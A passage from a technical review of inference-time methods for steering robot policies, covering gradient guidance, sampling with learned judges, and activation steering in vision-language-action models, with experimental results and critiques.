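The order reversed when the goal images were poor, with DynaGuide outperforming the policy trained on goal images. Du and Song set the target part to the desired position but randomised everything else, including the robot's pose. Such images are closer to what a user could photograph without first moving the robot through the task. The goal-image policy's success rate fell below 10%, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well on average, so its rate can't have been much above 50%. Du and Song explain the difference by saying that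 the goal-image policy had never received such mismatched pictures as input, whereas each network in DynaGuide still works on familiar input and the mismatch only affects the distances between features. Using 20 images also averages out some of the error.

When the operator named several acceptable behaviours, the robot performed one of them in about 80% of trials and chose fairly evenly among them. When the operator named behaviours to avoid, the robot almost never performed them and did something else instead. Using the same dynamics model to pick the best of five finished chunks worked less well in both cases, because all five may belong to the same behaviour when the robot is near an object.

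In another experiment, Du and Song removed most of the examples of turning on the switch from the base policy's training data. With only 1% of them left, DynaGuide still got the robot to turn on the switch in 40% of trials. However, they left the dynamics model's training data intact, so that model could supply knowledge of the switch that the policy mostly lacked. The result supports steering towards a mode that is rare in the policy's training data if plenty of data on it is available elsewhere.

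On a real arm, they steered a publicly available policy that puts a cup on a saucer. Given a red and a grey cup at equal distances, the robot took the cup of the requested colour and placed it correctly in 72.5% of trials on average. When the red cup stood behind the grey one, the robot grasped the red cup in 80% of 20 trials. A grasp alone counted as success in these trials because the base policy often misplaced the cup in this unfamiliar arrangement. Guidance towards a computer mouse, which the policy had not seen in training, doubled the number of attempts to grasp it, though the robot still went for the cup more often. The policy was used off the shelf, but the guide's training data included 500 new demonstrations with two cups, recorded in the experimental scene.

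### The same method as a baseline

*Behavior Uncloning*, by Hao Wang and colleagues, compares DynaGuide with its own method, which edits the policy's weights. The team ran DynaGuide's released code with its default settings, using 150 guided rollouts for each target mode. Unlike in CALVIN, the modes in these tasks are mostly different routes to one goal: left or right in Push-T, Push-Wall and a walking task for a four-legged robot, and one of four routes in Push-Pillars.

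| Task | In-mode success, unsteered | In-mode success, DynaGuide | Completion, unsteered | Completion, DynaGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50.0% | 49.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-Wall | 37.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| Push-Pillars | 21.5% | 34.3% | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Quadruped | 50.0% | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |

The averages combine three different outcomes. On Push-T and the quadruped, the guidance had almost no effect on the route. The quadruped went left in 54.7% of rollouts when the target was "left" and in 54.0% when it was "right". The corresponding figures for Push-T were 52.7% and 53.3%.

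With guidance on Push-Wall, about 98% of the completed rollouts took the requested route. In-mode success was 70%, mainly because the robot failed to finish some runs. The unsteered policy failed about as often.

On Push-Pillars, guidance raised the share of completed rollouts that took the requested route from 25% to 56%, but far fewer rollouts finished. The guided policy completed the requested route in only 14.7% of rollouts for one of the four routes, and in at most 45.3% for any route. Without steering, the policy completed its most common route in 54% of rollouts. Steering towards that route therefore seems to have made the policy less likely to complete it, although a difference of this size could partly be chance.

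DynaGuide was also slow, with 8.47 times the base policy's latency on Push-Wall. By default, it repeats each denoising step four times and passes a gradient back through the dynamics model each time. At that ratio of latencies, a policy that takes 0.1 seconds per chunk would take more than 0.8 seconds.

The settings are an obvious possible cause of the method's failure to have any effect on two of these tasks, after it reached 70% on CALVIN. Du and Song searched for the best $s$ and $\sigma$ in each of their experiments, usually ending up with $s$ between 1.2 and 1.8 and $\sigma$ between 20 and 40. With a single goal image and plain distances, $d$ is the negative distance divided by $\sigma$, so the size of the push depends on $s/\sigma$ and on the scale of the distances. Values that suit DINOv2's nearly 100,000 features may give far too weak a push with anything else. Three of the four policies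 in the comparison received coordinates instead of images, and if their guides compared coordinates too, the push could have been tiny. This can't be the whole explanation, because Push-Wall was one of the three and the quadruped used images.

The nature of the modes probably matters more. Du and Song say that it is difficult to specify how the robot should reach an outcome, because the goal images show only the outcome. In Push-T, the block ends up in the same place whichever way the robot goes round it, so a prediction of the final scene contains little information about the route, and no value of $s$ can make up for that. On Push-Wall, the goals evidently did distinguish the routes, perhaps by showing the robot's own position at the end. A fairer test of route steering would use images from halfway along the wanted route and a dynamics model that predicts only a short way ahead.

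The dynamics model may also have had too little data. The comparison used 60 to 120 demonstrations per task, much less data than the CALVIN recordings. But Push-Wall had the fewest demonstrations and the best result, so the amount of data doesn't explain the pattern by itself.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had more success with DynaGuide in *VLS*. They reran it on CALVIN as a baseline for their own method, and it improved on the base policy for both the fixed parts and the cubes. The two reruns suggest that DynaGuide does help with choosing between goals, but that this benefit doesn't necessarily carry over to choosing between routes.

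### Obeying the guide or staying within the training data

The drop in completion on Push-Pillars illustrates a general problem with guidance. A strong push can make the partly denoised action chunk unlike anything the denoiser was trained on. The denoiser's next noise estimate is then unreliable, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. A weak push avoids this but may not change the mode.

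*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off before DynaGuide. In its method, ITPS, a person steers the policy by clicking on a point, drawing a path or physically moving the arm. For a drawn path, the guide's objective is the sum of the distances between the planned and drawn positions, and its gradient enters the denoising steps much as in DynaGuide. ITPS doesn't need a dynamics model because the policies plan positions directly.

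The trade-off was clearest in a simulated block-stacking task, where the user sketched a path to the block the robot should move next. The researchers compared guiding all the denoising steps with stopping the guidance halfway.

| | Guidance throughout | Guidance in the first half only |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the intended block | 86% | 83% |
| Picked or placed a block successfully | 15% | 84% |
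| Both | 15% | 67% |

Stopping early lowered obedience by three percentage points and raised successful execution from 15% to 84%. The published percentages are consistent with as few as six or seven trials per method, so the exact values may mean little, but the difference in execution is very large.

The result makes sense because a chunk settles on one mode early in denoising, and the later steps fill in the details of the movement. Full guidance bent the path into the curve of the user's sketch, while early guidance let the policy produce a straight path to the intended block, like those it had learned. Most of the steering that is useful for choosing a mode seems to happen early.

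Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict this in *VG-Steer*, where they write that early, noisy steps tolerate only small corrections and later steps benefit from larger ones. But their aim is different. They copy the fine detail of a successful demonstration, such as the distance between gripper and object at each moment, and such detail takes shape late. They set the strength separately at each step by searching for the length of push that most reduces the guide's error, and make no push if none reduces it.

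ITPS's second remedy is called stochastic sampling. Yanwei Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary guidance tends to sample from something like the sum of the policy's and the guide's distributions. A path that runs through a wall can then be likely because it is likely under the guide alone. The product of the two distributions is better because it is high only where both are high. The formula with $\log p_k+s\,d$ does describe a product at each noise level, but ordinary guidance takes only one step per level, so the chunk doesn't have time to settle into that level's distribution. Stochastic sampling takes several steps at each level, adding fresh noise in between, and so comes closer to the product.

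A maze experiment tested this with a policy trained only on paths that avoid the walls. At each of 100 random locations, the policy received a sketched path that might cross a wall and generated 32 plans. Unsteered plans were on average 0.28 units from the sketch and hit a wall 1% of the time. Ordinary guidance reduced the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. Stochastic sampling with four steps at each noise level reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept collisions at 1%, even though its guidance setting was three times as high. DynaGuide uses the same technique when it repeats each denoising step four times.

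### Letting a vision-language model write the objective

Goal images give little information about how the robot should move, and sketches need a person present. In Vision-Language Steering (VLS), developed by Liu and colleagues, a vision-language model instead writes the objective as a short program. VLS needs no further training and works on diffusion and flow-matching policies.

The vision-language model first identifies the relevant objects from the camera image and the instruction. A segmentation network outlines them, and a depth camera locates them in space, which yields a few three-dimensional keypoints. The model then divides the task into stages and writes a reward function for each, using only differentiable operations such as distances and dot products. If the task is to put an orange on a green plate, the first function might reward a small distance between the gripper and the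 orange, and the second a small distance between the orange and the plate. The gradient of the current stage's reward function replaces $\nabla d$ in the guidance formula.

VLS denoises a batch of chunks together. Early on, a repulsive term keeps the chunks apart to stop them all falling into the same mode. At each step, the program duplicates chunks with high rewards and drops those with low rewards. Removing the gradient cut the success rate to nearly zero on the tasks tested, while removing the repulsion or the duplication had smaller effects. Larger batches improved success but took longer. Liu and colleagues name latency as the method's main limitation.

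The guidance strength also changes during a run:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\max}\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(1-\frac{R_t}{R_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

$R_t$ is the reward of the latest chunk and $R_{\text{base}}$ that of the first chunk in the stage. The strength starts at half its maximum. If the reward doubles, the strength falls to 27% of its maximum, which leaves the delicate final movements to the base policy. As printed, the formula does this only for positive rewards. If the reward is a negative distance that improves from −0.4 to −0.1, the strength rises from 50% to 68% of its maximum when it should fall. A model that writes its own reward functions therefore has to keep every reward positive.

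On CALVIN, VLS reached 94% with the cubes and 87% with the fixed parts. The paper reports VLS's lead over earlier steering methods as 15 to 25 percentage points in one place and up to 31 in another. ITPS did reasonably well on the fixed parts but failed on the cubes, whose positions change between trials.

A harder test used LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or changes the instructions in tasks that a policy has already learned. A version of the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 23.7% of episodes on its own and 36.8% with VLS. Success rose from 10.5% to 41% in one set of tasks with changed instructions, but only from 41% to 42% in one with moved objects. On a real arm, π0.5 scored 69% on familiar tasks with VLS and 50% without it. When a mug that the policy had never seen replaced the familiar object, it scored 40% with VLS and zero without. The scoring gave half credit for grasping the right object, so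 these scores may differ from the share of tasks completed.

These experiments measured whether the robot did the right task in changed conditions, not whether it took the requested route when several would work. In principle, VLS is better suited than DynaGuide to selecting a route, because a reward function can score the path itself, for instance by rewarding positions to the left of an obstacle.

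Not every preference can be written as such a function. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that steering inside the action distribution can handle only preferences that are roughly differentiable or that a verifier can check on samples. "Wait until she is looking", for example, is harder to write as a function than "keep the cup 10 cm above the table", which is a distance. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) also has a foundation model infer the goal and write the objective, but improves the policy's proposals with an evolutionary search.

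### When the objective is wrong

Guidance makes the robot follow whatever the objective rewards, even when the objective is faulty. The base policy offers some protection if the objective rewards a movement unlike any demonstration. In the maze experiment, when a sketch went through a wall, the policy with stochastic sampling produced a nearby path that avoided the wall.

Learned guides can fail in a less visible way. The gradient leads towards chunks that the guide scores highly, including some for which the guide's score is wrong. Bucker and colleagues warn that learned reward models are prone to this in unfamiliar conditions, which is when people most want to correct a policy. Their safeguard rejects a push that doesn't reduce the error measured by the guide, so it can't detect when the guide itself is wrong.

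VLS has a similar weakness. Suppose the vision-language model attaches the keypoint for "green plate" to the red plate. As the orange approaches the red plate, the reward rises past its threshold, and the program treats the stage as finished. VLS then uses the vision-language model to interpret what has happened, which may catch the error, but this check relies on the same model that made it. The ablation tests removed parts of the guidance but didn't include deliberately wrong reward functions.

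The base policy gives no protection if the objective selects a mode that the policy has learned but the operator doesn't want. In the knife handover, a guide that mislabels the handle and the blade would push the robot towards a blade-first handover. Because the policy has learned that movement well, nothing in the denoising would correct it, and the task completion rate could stay at 100%. Evaluators could measure this risk with only a few extra rollouts per task, by swapping such labels on purpose and counting how often the robot follows the wrong one.

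## Sampling several actions and choosing one in the wanted mode

A diffusion policy turns each draw of noise into an action chunk. An operator can therefore leave the denoising alone, let the frozen policy propose several finished chunks, and have the robot execute the one with the best expected result. For an observation $o$, an instruction $\ell$ and $N$ proposed chunks $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the choice is

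$$a^\star=\arg\max_{a_i}\;R\bigl(f(o,a_i);\,\ell\bigr)$$

where $f$ predicts what each chunk would lead to and $R$ is the judge, a model that scores how well that outcome fits the instruction. Some methods skip the prediction and score the chunk directly.

Each action chunk sampled this way is one the policy could have produced by itself, whereas gradient guidance can push a chunk away from anything the policy has learned. Sampling also doesn't need the policy's weights or a differentiable judge, so it works on policies that emit tokens or run behind an online interface. It only works, however, if at least one sample is in the wanted mode and the judge can identify it.

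### Ranking by expected success

Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, present V-GPS, a method that scores actions directly with a value function, a critic that rates a proposed action from the camera image and the instruction. They trained the value function on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations, treating the last three steps of each as success. On a real arm, the policy proposed 50 actions at every time step and the robot executed the one with the highest value. Over six tasks with 20 trials each, this raised the average success rate of Octo-small-1.5, a publicly available generalist policy, from 24% to 44%.

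Ranking the actions adds little time. With a similar policy, choosing among 50 actions lengthened each step from 0.075 to 0.12 seconds. The ranking also produces the gain. On a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a basket, picking one of the proposals at random left success at 49%, while picking by value raised it to 84%.

V-GPS mainly corrected poor grasps and badly timed releases, such as dropping a mushroom before it was over the cloth. Its value function estimates progress towards finishing the task, so it should score two modes that finish equally well about the same. Someone who wants the robot to hold a cup by its handle needs a scoring method that accounts for how the robot grasps.

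### Predicting the result and describing it in words

FOREWARN, from *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), uses such a judge. Its base policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task, divided evenly between modes. In the cup task, the robot grasps the handle in half of the demonstrations and the rim in the other half, with part of the gripper inside the cup. It can hold a bag of chips by the middle or the top edge. Moving a fork into a bowl has four modes, because the robot can hold the handle or the tines and drop the fork from high or low.

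A decision takes four steps:

1. The policy samples 100 action plans. A clustering algorithm sorts them into six groups by the shape of the movement and averages each group into one candidate.
2. A world model, which plays the same part as DynaGuide's dynamics model, computes the future of each candidate as a series of compact codes. Its training data include failed runs, so that it can predict bad outcomes too.
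3. A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on hand-written descriptions, turns each series of codes into a sentence, for instance that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same model reads the six sentences and the instruction, and picks a candidate.

The table compares FOREWARN with the unsteered policy and with a classifier that predicts success from the world model's codes without using words. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task in a way that suited the instruction, so these are in-mode success rates.

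| Instruction | Method | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Unsteered | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| | FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| | Classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New | Unsteered | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| | FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| | Classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The paper reports 20 trials per method, but its error margins are consistent with ten trials per cell. If there were only ten, a difference of ten percentage points amounts to one trial.

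The new instruction for the cup adds that the handle is covered in oil, which makes the rim the better place to grasp. The classifier had learned from runs labelled under the old instruction, so it presumably kept choosing the handle. If so, it effectively steered the robot into the wrong mode, which would explain why the result was worse than with no steering. FOREWARN could adapt because it uses the preference only in the last step, as text.

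The world model makes the vision-language model's descriptions of outcomes much more accurate. Wu and colleagues found that 82% of descriptions were correct when the fine-tuned vision-language model received the world model's codes, compared with 37% when they fine-tuned the same model to use the current camera images and the planned actions instead. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, described 52% of outcomes correctly from images of the actual runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may not need fine-tuning.

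FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to make a decision, which is too long for a policy that replans several times a second. It instead chooses among long plans, once for picking up the fork and once for placing it, which also keeps the robot on one route between choices.

### Choosing by sight and refining by touch

A judge that relies on predicted images may choose the right object but miss a bad grip. ViTaL (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*) uses vision to choose the mode and then touch to correct the contact. Its three real-world tasks each have two targets: wiping orange or black marks off a board, putting a peg into the left or right hole with about 1 mm to spare, and carrying liquid in a dropper to a yellow or blue cup.

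ViTaL samples ten action chunks from the policy and extends each to 16 steps by predicting the next images and feeding them back into the policy. A general-purpose reward model then scores the predicted images against the instruction. Extending the chunks helps because the first few steps often look the same for both targets.

Next, ViTaL takes the first eight steps of the winning sequence, adds some noise back and denoises them again, using a gradient to raise the touch score. This score measures how closely the predicted signal from a fingertip sensor matches a phrase such as "grasp lightly". The amount of added noise limits how far the steps can change, so a little keeps them in the chosen mode, but a lot could move them to another.

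Wu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, ten for each target, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot chose the right target and made good contact. ViTaL improved overall success by 51% over the base policy and by at least 33% over steering with vision or touch alone, apparently in percentage points. Steering with vision alone often found the right target but spilled liquid or left marks half wiped, while touch alone improved the contact but didn't reliably find the right target. Adding the visual and touch scores and choosing the best of ten sampled actions did at least 20% worse than ViTaL, because the visual score could outweigh the touch score.

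A visual error can still disrupt the contact even when the two stages are separated. In the dropper task, ViTaL changes the touch goal from a light to a heavy grasp once the visual score exceeds 0.7. If the score wrongly exceeds 0.7 before the dropper arrives, the robot will squeeze too early.

### Whether any candidate shows the wanted mode

Selection fails if none of the candidates shows the wanted mode. If the mode has probability $p$ in each sample and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ shows it is

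$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p=0.05$, this gives 40% with 10 samples and 92% with 50. Reaching 95% takes 59.

The calculation applies to a single observation, and averaging the probability over many observations can be misleading. Suppose a policy goes left half the time from one starting position in ten and never from the other nine. The average probability of going left is 5%, but even a thousand samples at each position would find a left-going chunk from only one position in ten. The collapsed Push-T policies of Zhang and colleagues show that this is a realistic concern.

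The robot may also need several chunks to establish a route. If it has to pick the rare mode twice in a row, and the first choice doesn't make the second more likely, the chance of doing so falls to 16% with 10 samples and 85% with 50. Longer plans reduce this problem.

If a mode has a probability of 5%, FOREWARN's 100 samples would include it at least once in 99% of decisions. But only about five of the plans would be in that mode, and the clustering might merge them with a more common one. The average of the merged cluster could then be a path between the two modes. The published experiments don't test modes this rare, because the unsteered robots already did what the operator wanted in 10% to 50% of runs.

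Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) report in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* that diffusion policies trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, so the $N$ sampled actions are nearly identical and there is little to choose between. In their simulated single-task experiments, they stopped training early to keep the proposals varied. This made the base policies slightly worse, so part of the improvement from steering may only have recovered the performance lost by stopping early.

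### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose half of the candidates are bad, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 450 good and 25 bad. A candidate picked at random from those accepted then has a 5.3% chance (25 in 475) of being bad.

The same judge does far worse when the wanted mode is rare. If only 5% of candidates are good, it accepts 45 good ones and 47.5 bad ones per 1,000, and 51% of the accepted candidates are bad. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share. If the judge's errors are independent and the robot executes a random accepted candidate, the possible results of a decision are:

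| Samples | Nothing accepted | Good candidate executed | Bad candidate executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| 50 | 1% | 48% | 51% |

Going from 10 to 50 samples makes the wanted mode much more likely to appear, but it also raises the chance of executing a bad candidate from 32% to 51%. Steering towards a rare mode requires a judge that rejects nearly all bad candidates. A judge that accepts 0.5% of them instead of 5% would lower the chance of executing one from 51% to about 10%.

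Real judges have made more mistakes than the one in this example. Wu and colleagues also tested FOREWARN as a monitor that accepts or rejects a single plan, using 20 trajectories for each of the cup and bag tasks. Averaged over the two tasks, it accepted 76% of good plans and 11% of bad ones under the instructions used in training. Under new instructions, it accepted 73% of good plans and 22% of bad ones. If half of the candidates were bad, 13% of the accepted plans would be bad under the training instructions and 23% under the new ones. ViTaL's visual judge ranked every pair of runs as people did for the dropper, but only 72.5% of pairs for inserting the peg, where guessing would give 50%.

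Most of these methods choose the candidate with the highest score, which is also likely to be an overestimate. Each score combines the candidate's true quality with some error, and the highest score is likely to include a large error in the candidate's favour. If all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overestimates quality by 1.5 on average with 10 candidates and by 2.5 with 100.

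This overestimate doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. If the errors are about equally large for all candidates, good actions are still chosen more often, and a larger sample usually helps. But a larger sample can make the choice worse when the judge makes its largest errors on unusual actions that were rare in its training data. The sample then contains more of these actions, and any one of them is chosen if its score is high enough.

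Nakamoto and colleagues observed such a decline on the eggplant task, where the unsteered policy succeeded in 49% of runs. They compared training the value function with Cal-QL, which lowers the estimates for actions missing from the training data, and with IQL, which has no such penalty.

| Candidates | Success with IQL | Success with Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
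| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With IQL, choosing from 30 or more candidates was worse than not choosing at all. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute this to the selection exploiting errors in the value function. Cal-QL held up until 50 candidates, but its success fell at 100. On a second task, picking up a can, neither IQL nor Cal-QL showed a clear trend. The number of candidates therefore has to be tuned for each task and value function. In their main simulated experiments, Nakamoto and colleagues tried several settings for each policy and reported the best, so those results are somewhat inflated.

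V-GPS also has a setting that samples the action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the estimated value. A larger $\beta$ gives the value function less influence and the policy more, so an action whose value is overestimated is less certain to be chosen.

### Training the judge on the policy's own runs

Attarian and colleagues argue that a judge should be trained on the failures of the policy it will steer. Developers normally run a policy many times to measure its success rate, so collecting this data requires no extra runs. Attarian and colleagues label each run as a success or a failure and train a small network on the labelled runs. One version of the network predicts whether the run will succeed. The other estimates $\gamma^{T-t}r$, where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $T-t$ is the number of steps left, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that faster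 success scores higher.

In one example of the method, a point has to cross a wall through either a wide or a narrow gap. The demonstrations use both gaps equally, but slight disturbances at deployment make the narrow one hard to pass. The unsteered policy succeeded in 59% of 1,000 runs. Choosing the best of 30 candidates raised this to 90%, mainly by sending more runs through the wide gap.

The method also worked on a real two-armed robot, where choosing the best of ten samples raised success by 25 to 80 percentage points on five tasks. The judges were trained on 60 runs per task, and the tests used 20 trials per method. In simulation, the method raised the average success of the VLA π0.5 from 25.5% to 56.3% on 11 tasks where π0.5 performed poorly, though this took 3,000 practice runs per task. V-GPS lowered average success to 17.2%, probably because its value function had not been trained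 on these scenes. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) finds that judging actions by their predicted consequences outperforms V-GPS on average in four simulated tasks.

To test whether a judge needs runs from the policy it judges, Attarian and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations by operators of mixed skill and another on demonstrations by skilled operators, then swapped the policies' judges. With the other policy's judge, choosing the best of ten samples changed success by between −2.3 and +3.0 percentage points. They conclude that a policy's own runs are crucial. That seems too strong for one case, in which the success rate of the policy trained on skilled demonstrations rose from 90.7% to 93.7% with the other policy's judge and to 94.4% with its own.

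These judges learn which mode succeeds, and that may not be the mode the operator wants. In the wall example, the judge would favour the wide gap even if the operator had a reason to use the narrow one. Someone could label the same runs by mode as well as by success, but training would then require enough successful runs in the wanted mode.

### Letting the judge ask or decline

FOREWARN always picks one of its six candidates, even if all are wrong or the instruction is ambiguous. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option and lets the robot ask a question when several answers remain plausible. A general vision-language model, this time without fine-tuning, describes the predicted outcomes of ten action sequences, and another assigns a probability to each distinct description.

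These probabilities tend to be overconfident. Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidates use the right-hand hole. A simple query makes the model favour that hole strongly, even though the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list possible meanings $\theta$ of the instruction $\mathcal L$ first, and then combine its answers for each:

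$$P(y\mid \text{descriptions},\mathcal L)=\sum_\theta P(y\mid \text{descriptions},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal L)$$

If the model gives a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" should now receive about 10%.

The second correction, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to decide how improbable an answer must be before the robot can rule it out. The examples are 80 task sequences with every correct answer marked at each step. The score of a sequence is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct answers. For a target of 85%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores, and at deployment the robot keeps every answer whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q=0.8$, it keeps all answers with a probability of 20% or more.

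If only one candidate remains, the robot acts. If several answers remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, a person corrects the movement, and a small added network later learns from the corrections.

Yuan and colleagues tested 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. When the robot sorted a cup into one of two bins, FOREWARN improved on the base policy by 45 percentage points with clear instructions but only 15 with ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points with ambiguous instructions, or three runs out of 20.

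Conformal prediction guarantees that the kept answers include all the correct ones in at least 85% of cases, provided that new cases resemble the labelled ones and that the descriptions are accurate. Accurate descriptions are hard to ensure. If the world model predicts a grasp by the handle when the robot will grasp the rim, the judge can give a wrong answer a high probability, and no threshold on its probabilities will reveal the mistake.

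The 85% also covers cases where the robot asks for help. If it acts without asking in half of all cases, and all the permitted errors occur in those cases, up to 30% of the actions it takes could be wrong. A stricter target would reduce this risk but make the robot ask for help more often. The calibration also depends on the policy's proposals, so Yuan and colleagues repeat it after training the network that adds corrections.

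## Turning "slow" and "low" up inside the network

The methods so far change the network's input or act on its output. Activation steering changes the values the network computes in between. It requires access to the policy's internals but not a denoiser, so it also works on VLAs that output action tokens. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) brought the technique to VLAs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They looked for units that correspond to words such as "slow" and "low" and increased their activations.

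### Reading a layer through the words it favours

The backbone of a VLA is a transformer, a stack of layers that each add something to a running vector. Part of each layer is a feed-forward network, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ of unit $i$ depends on the layer's input $x$. The unit's value vector $w_i$ is a row of the weight matrix and stays the same for every input, so the input only determines how much of each value vector the layer adds.

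At the end of the network, an output matrix turns the running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying that matrix to a single value vector shows which tokens' scores the unit raises most, a technique from language model research. In one VLA, a value vector had "slow", "slowest" and "calm" among its top ten tokens.

A policy trained to output only robot actions might not retain such words. Häon and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer in π0 and in the vision-language model from which its developers had trained it. They found patterns at similar rates in both models, counting a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Action tokens appeared among the top 30 in every layer, and most often in the last.

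To steer the policy, an operator chooses a cluster $S$ of units whose tokens fit the wanted word and overwrites their activations with a constant $\alpha$:

$$\tilde f_i(x)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } i\in S\\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting the activation of each unit $i$ in $S$ to $\alpha$ shifts the layer's output by $\sum_{i\in S}(\alpha-f_i(x))\,w_i$. If a unit's activation would have been 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 10, this adds 9.5 times the unit's value vector $w_i$ to the output. The method needs no training, examples or practice on the robot.

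### "Fast" and "slow" in simulation

Häon and colleagues first tested this on OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA with 7 billion parameters. They ran ten rollouts per setting on each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The clusters contained 10 or 20 of the network's roughly 352,000 units, and $\alpha$ ranged from 2 to 20. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme case.

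All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 (negligible) to 1.42 (large). The 27.73% figure compares two steered policies with each other, so the same result could appear if the "slow" clusters shortened the movements and the "fast" clusters did nothing. A larger displacement also does not mean that the robot finished sooner, since an arm that wanders covers more distance too.

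A second experiment compared "up" clusters from different depths of the network. The hand's average displacement along the measured axis was 0.086 with units from the later half, 0.007 with units from the earlier half, and 0.098 with units from all layers. Units whose top tokens include "up" therefore seem to affect movement mainly when they are in the network's later half.

### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

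The tests on a real UR5 arm used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. It could not do the tasks on this arm as it was, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations. In 75 of these, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, with 25 demonstrations each at low, medium and high carrying heights. In another 120, it put a toy seal on a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so any link between the word "low" and a low path had to come from earlier training.

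For each word, Häon and colleagues picked the six value vectors whose top tokens contained the chosen keywords most often, and steered them with a coefficient of 10. They compared this with the unsteered policy, steering six random vectors, and an instruction that started with the keyword, such as "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten rollouts.

The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements per step. Random vectors made little difference, so disturbing six arbitrary units isn't enough to produce these effects. Changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. The "high" and "fast" clusters, however, gave results much like the unsteered policy's. Häon and colleagues suggest that the unsteered movements may already have been high and fast by the model's standards. Another explanation is that these clusters have little influence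 on the robot's movement, whatever words they favour.

A more serious limitation of the speed test is that Häon and colleagues computed every condition's action at each step but executed only the unsteered one. This let them compare all conditions on the same scenes, but it meant that the steered policy's slower movements never affected its later camera images. In closed loop, a "slow" policy might predict such a small movement that the next image looks almost the same, then predict another tiny movement, and never reach the seal. The test can't detect this failure, so it shows that steering changes predicted speed but not that the robot can do the task slowly in closed loop. The height test did execute the steered actions.

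Häon and colleagues acknowledge that they form clusters from the meanings of tokens, not from the robot's behaviour, so a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In their published lists, some vectors match their cluster's label only loosely: half of the "slow" cluster favoured "safe" instead, two of the six "fast" vectors favoured "risk", and two of the six "low" vectors also had "high" among their top tokens. They also found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and they don't know how fine-tuning affects steering. All their tests were pick-and-place tasks with one arm.

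### Why a constant push fails as the scene changes

A constant $\alpha$ applies the same setting whether the arm is crossing free space or reaching into a narrow opening. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting a mug in a microwave. Steering it to move higher helps the mug clear the edge, but the same push then drives the mug into the top of the microwave. The errors also build up, because each steered action changes the next camera image. If the arm is already too high, that image may be unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the policy's next action less reliable even before steering is added.

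Engineers usually solve such problems with feedback: measure the quantity, compare it with a target and adjust the push. Babu and colleagues do this with a PID controller, a standard device in industry. If $e^t$ is the target height or speed minus the measured one at step $t$, the strength is

$$\alpha^t=K_P\,e^t+K_I\sum_{\tau\le t}e^\tau+K_D\,(e^t-e^{t-1})$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The controller keeps $\alpha^t$ between 0 and 20. A second version replaces the formula with a small network that sets a separate strength for each unit. Babu and colleagues train this network for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for achieving the wanted height or speed and for completing the task.

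They tested both controllers on OpenVLA in four LIBERO task sets, with 20 rollouts for each of the 40 tasks. These are the averages over the four sets:

| | Mean height | Completion, height steering | Mean speed | Completion, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant, $\alpha=5$ | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
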